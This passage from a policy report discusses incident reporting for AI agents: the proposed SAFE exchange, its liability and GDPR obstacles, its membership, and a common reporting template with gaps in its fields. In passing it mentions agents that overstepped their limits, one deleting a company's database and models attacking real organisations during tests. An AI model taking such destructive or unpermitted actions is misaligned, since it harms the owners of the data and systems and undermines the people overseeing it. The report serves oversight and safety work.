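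This is a serious objection, though the comparison with aviation makes it seem slightly stronger than it is. The aviation protection does not cover accidents or crimes, so even a close copy of it would be most useful for near misses and might not protect a company whose agent had already caused serious damage. Companies may also have to preserve logs once they expect a lawsuit, whether or not they belong to SAFE.

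The alliance expects companies to participate anyway, because security teams already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback. But a company that warns others about an attacker is usually describing somebody else's wrongdoing, while a company that reports a break-in by its own agent is describing a possible fault in its own product or practices. McGregor similarly argues that companies find it commercially simpler to collaborate on security, while product liability makes accident data politically difficult. The alliance's experience with threat sharing is therefore weaker evidence that companies will report accidents.

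In an opinion piece for SC Media, the founders of AIUC, a company that sells insurance for AI agents, propose anonymous reporting. Companies could describe which safeguards failed without giving their names. This could work well for a deletion inside one company. It is less useful for an intrusion, because under SAFE the operator should also tell the victim, who can then sue.

Sharing can also create legal duties. In NIST's slides from the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, warns against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting obligations. For example, a report from SAFE could make a European company aware of a breach and start its 72-hour reporting deadline under the GDPR. That may be good for the people affected, but a cautious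 lawyer might advise the company not to join.

#### Who has joined

The alliance had more than 120 members in August, including Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, which helped write the draft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models attacked real organisations during tests, so the exchange would lack direct reports from the operators in some of the most important cases.

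The Frontier Model Forum gives leading developers another way to share information, but an agent deleting the wrong database does not fit well into any of the forum's three categories: vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

SAFE is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed the draft as a current request for comments in early September, and there has been no public sign since that the exchange is operating.

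### A common reporting template

Records from these channels would be easier to compare if reporters answered the same questions, and Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for this. A reporter can file an initial, follow-up or final report, linked by one incident number, and mark dates and some damage figures as known, estimated or unknown. Reporters describe what the system did separately from the suspected causes, and may list the cause as "unknown".

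The template would record some facts about agents well. Reporters can describe the system's autonomy, its tools and its interactions with other systems, and can list more than one AI system. Separate fields for when the incident began and when it was detected would have shown the long delay in the Medicare case.

Other fields fit the example events poorly. The options for intended use include facial recognition, recruitment and conversational AI, but not coding or shopping, so PocketOS would have to choose "other". The list of harms has no option for lost data, so the company could record only the consequences of the loss, such as financial harm, or again choose "other". The template also has no field for an attacker or for what the agent had permission to do. Both could go in the free text, but they would then be hard to search for.

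The end date is particularly awkward because the template defines it as the date when the AI system returned to normal functioning. At PocketOS, the agent may have worked normally after the deletion, while the company waited until Sunday for its data. A separate date for the end of the harm would solve this.

A common form would not settle what counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database includes near harm, while the OECD classes events without actual harm as hazards, not incidents. AIAAIC, another public collection, includes potential harm but requires the event to have become public. If Railway's delay had saved the PocketOS data, the event could have qualified for the AI Incident Database but been only a hazard for the OECD. AIAAIC could have included it only if it had become public.

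Sidhu and colleagues also leave open when one incident ends and another begins. If the same agent fault deletes files for a thousand users, a database could reasonably record one incident or a thousand. Recording one is better for counting distinct faults, while recording a thousand is better for measuring harm, so a record should include both the fault and the number of times it caused damage.

Unreported near misses are a harder problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. People have a reason to report when their files disappear, but may not notice when a permission check stops the same deletion. The proposed template doesn't help, because it requires reporters to name the affected parties and the type of harm. A company could add a "no harm occurred" option and have its permission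 system log each destructive command it blocks.
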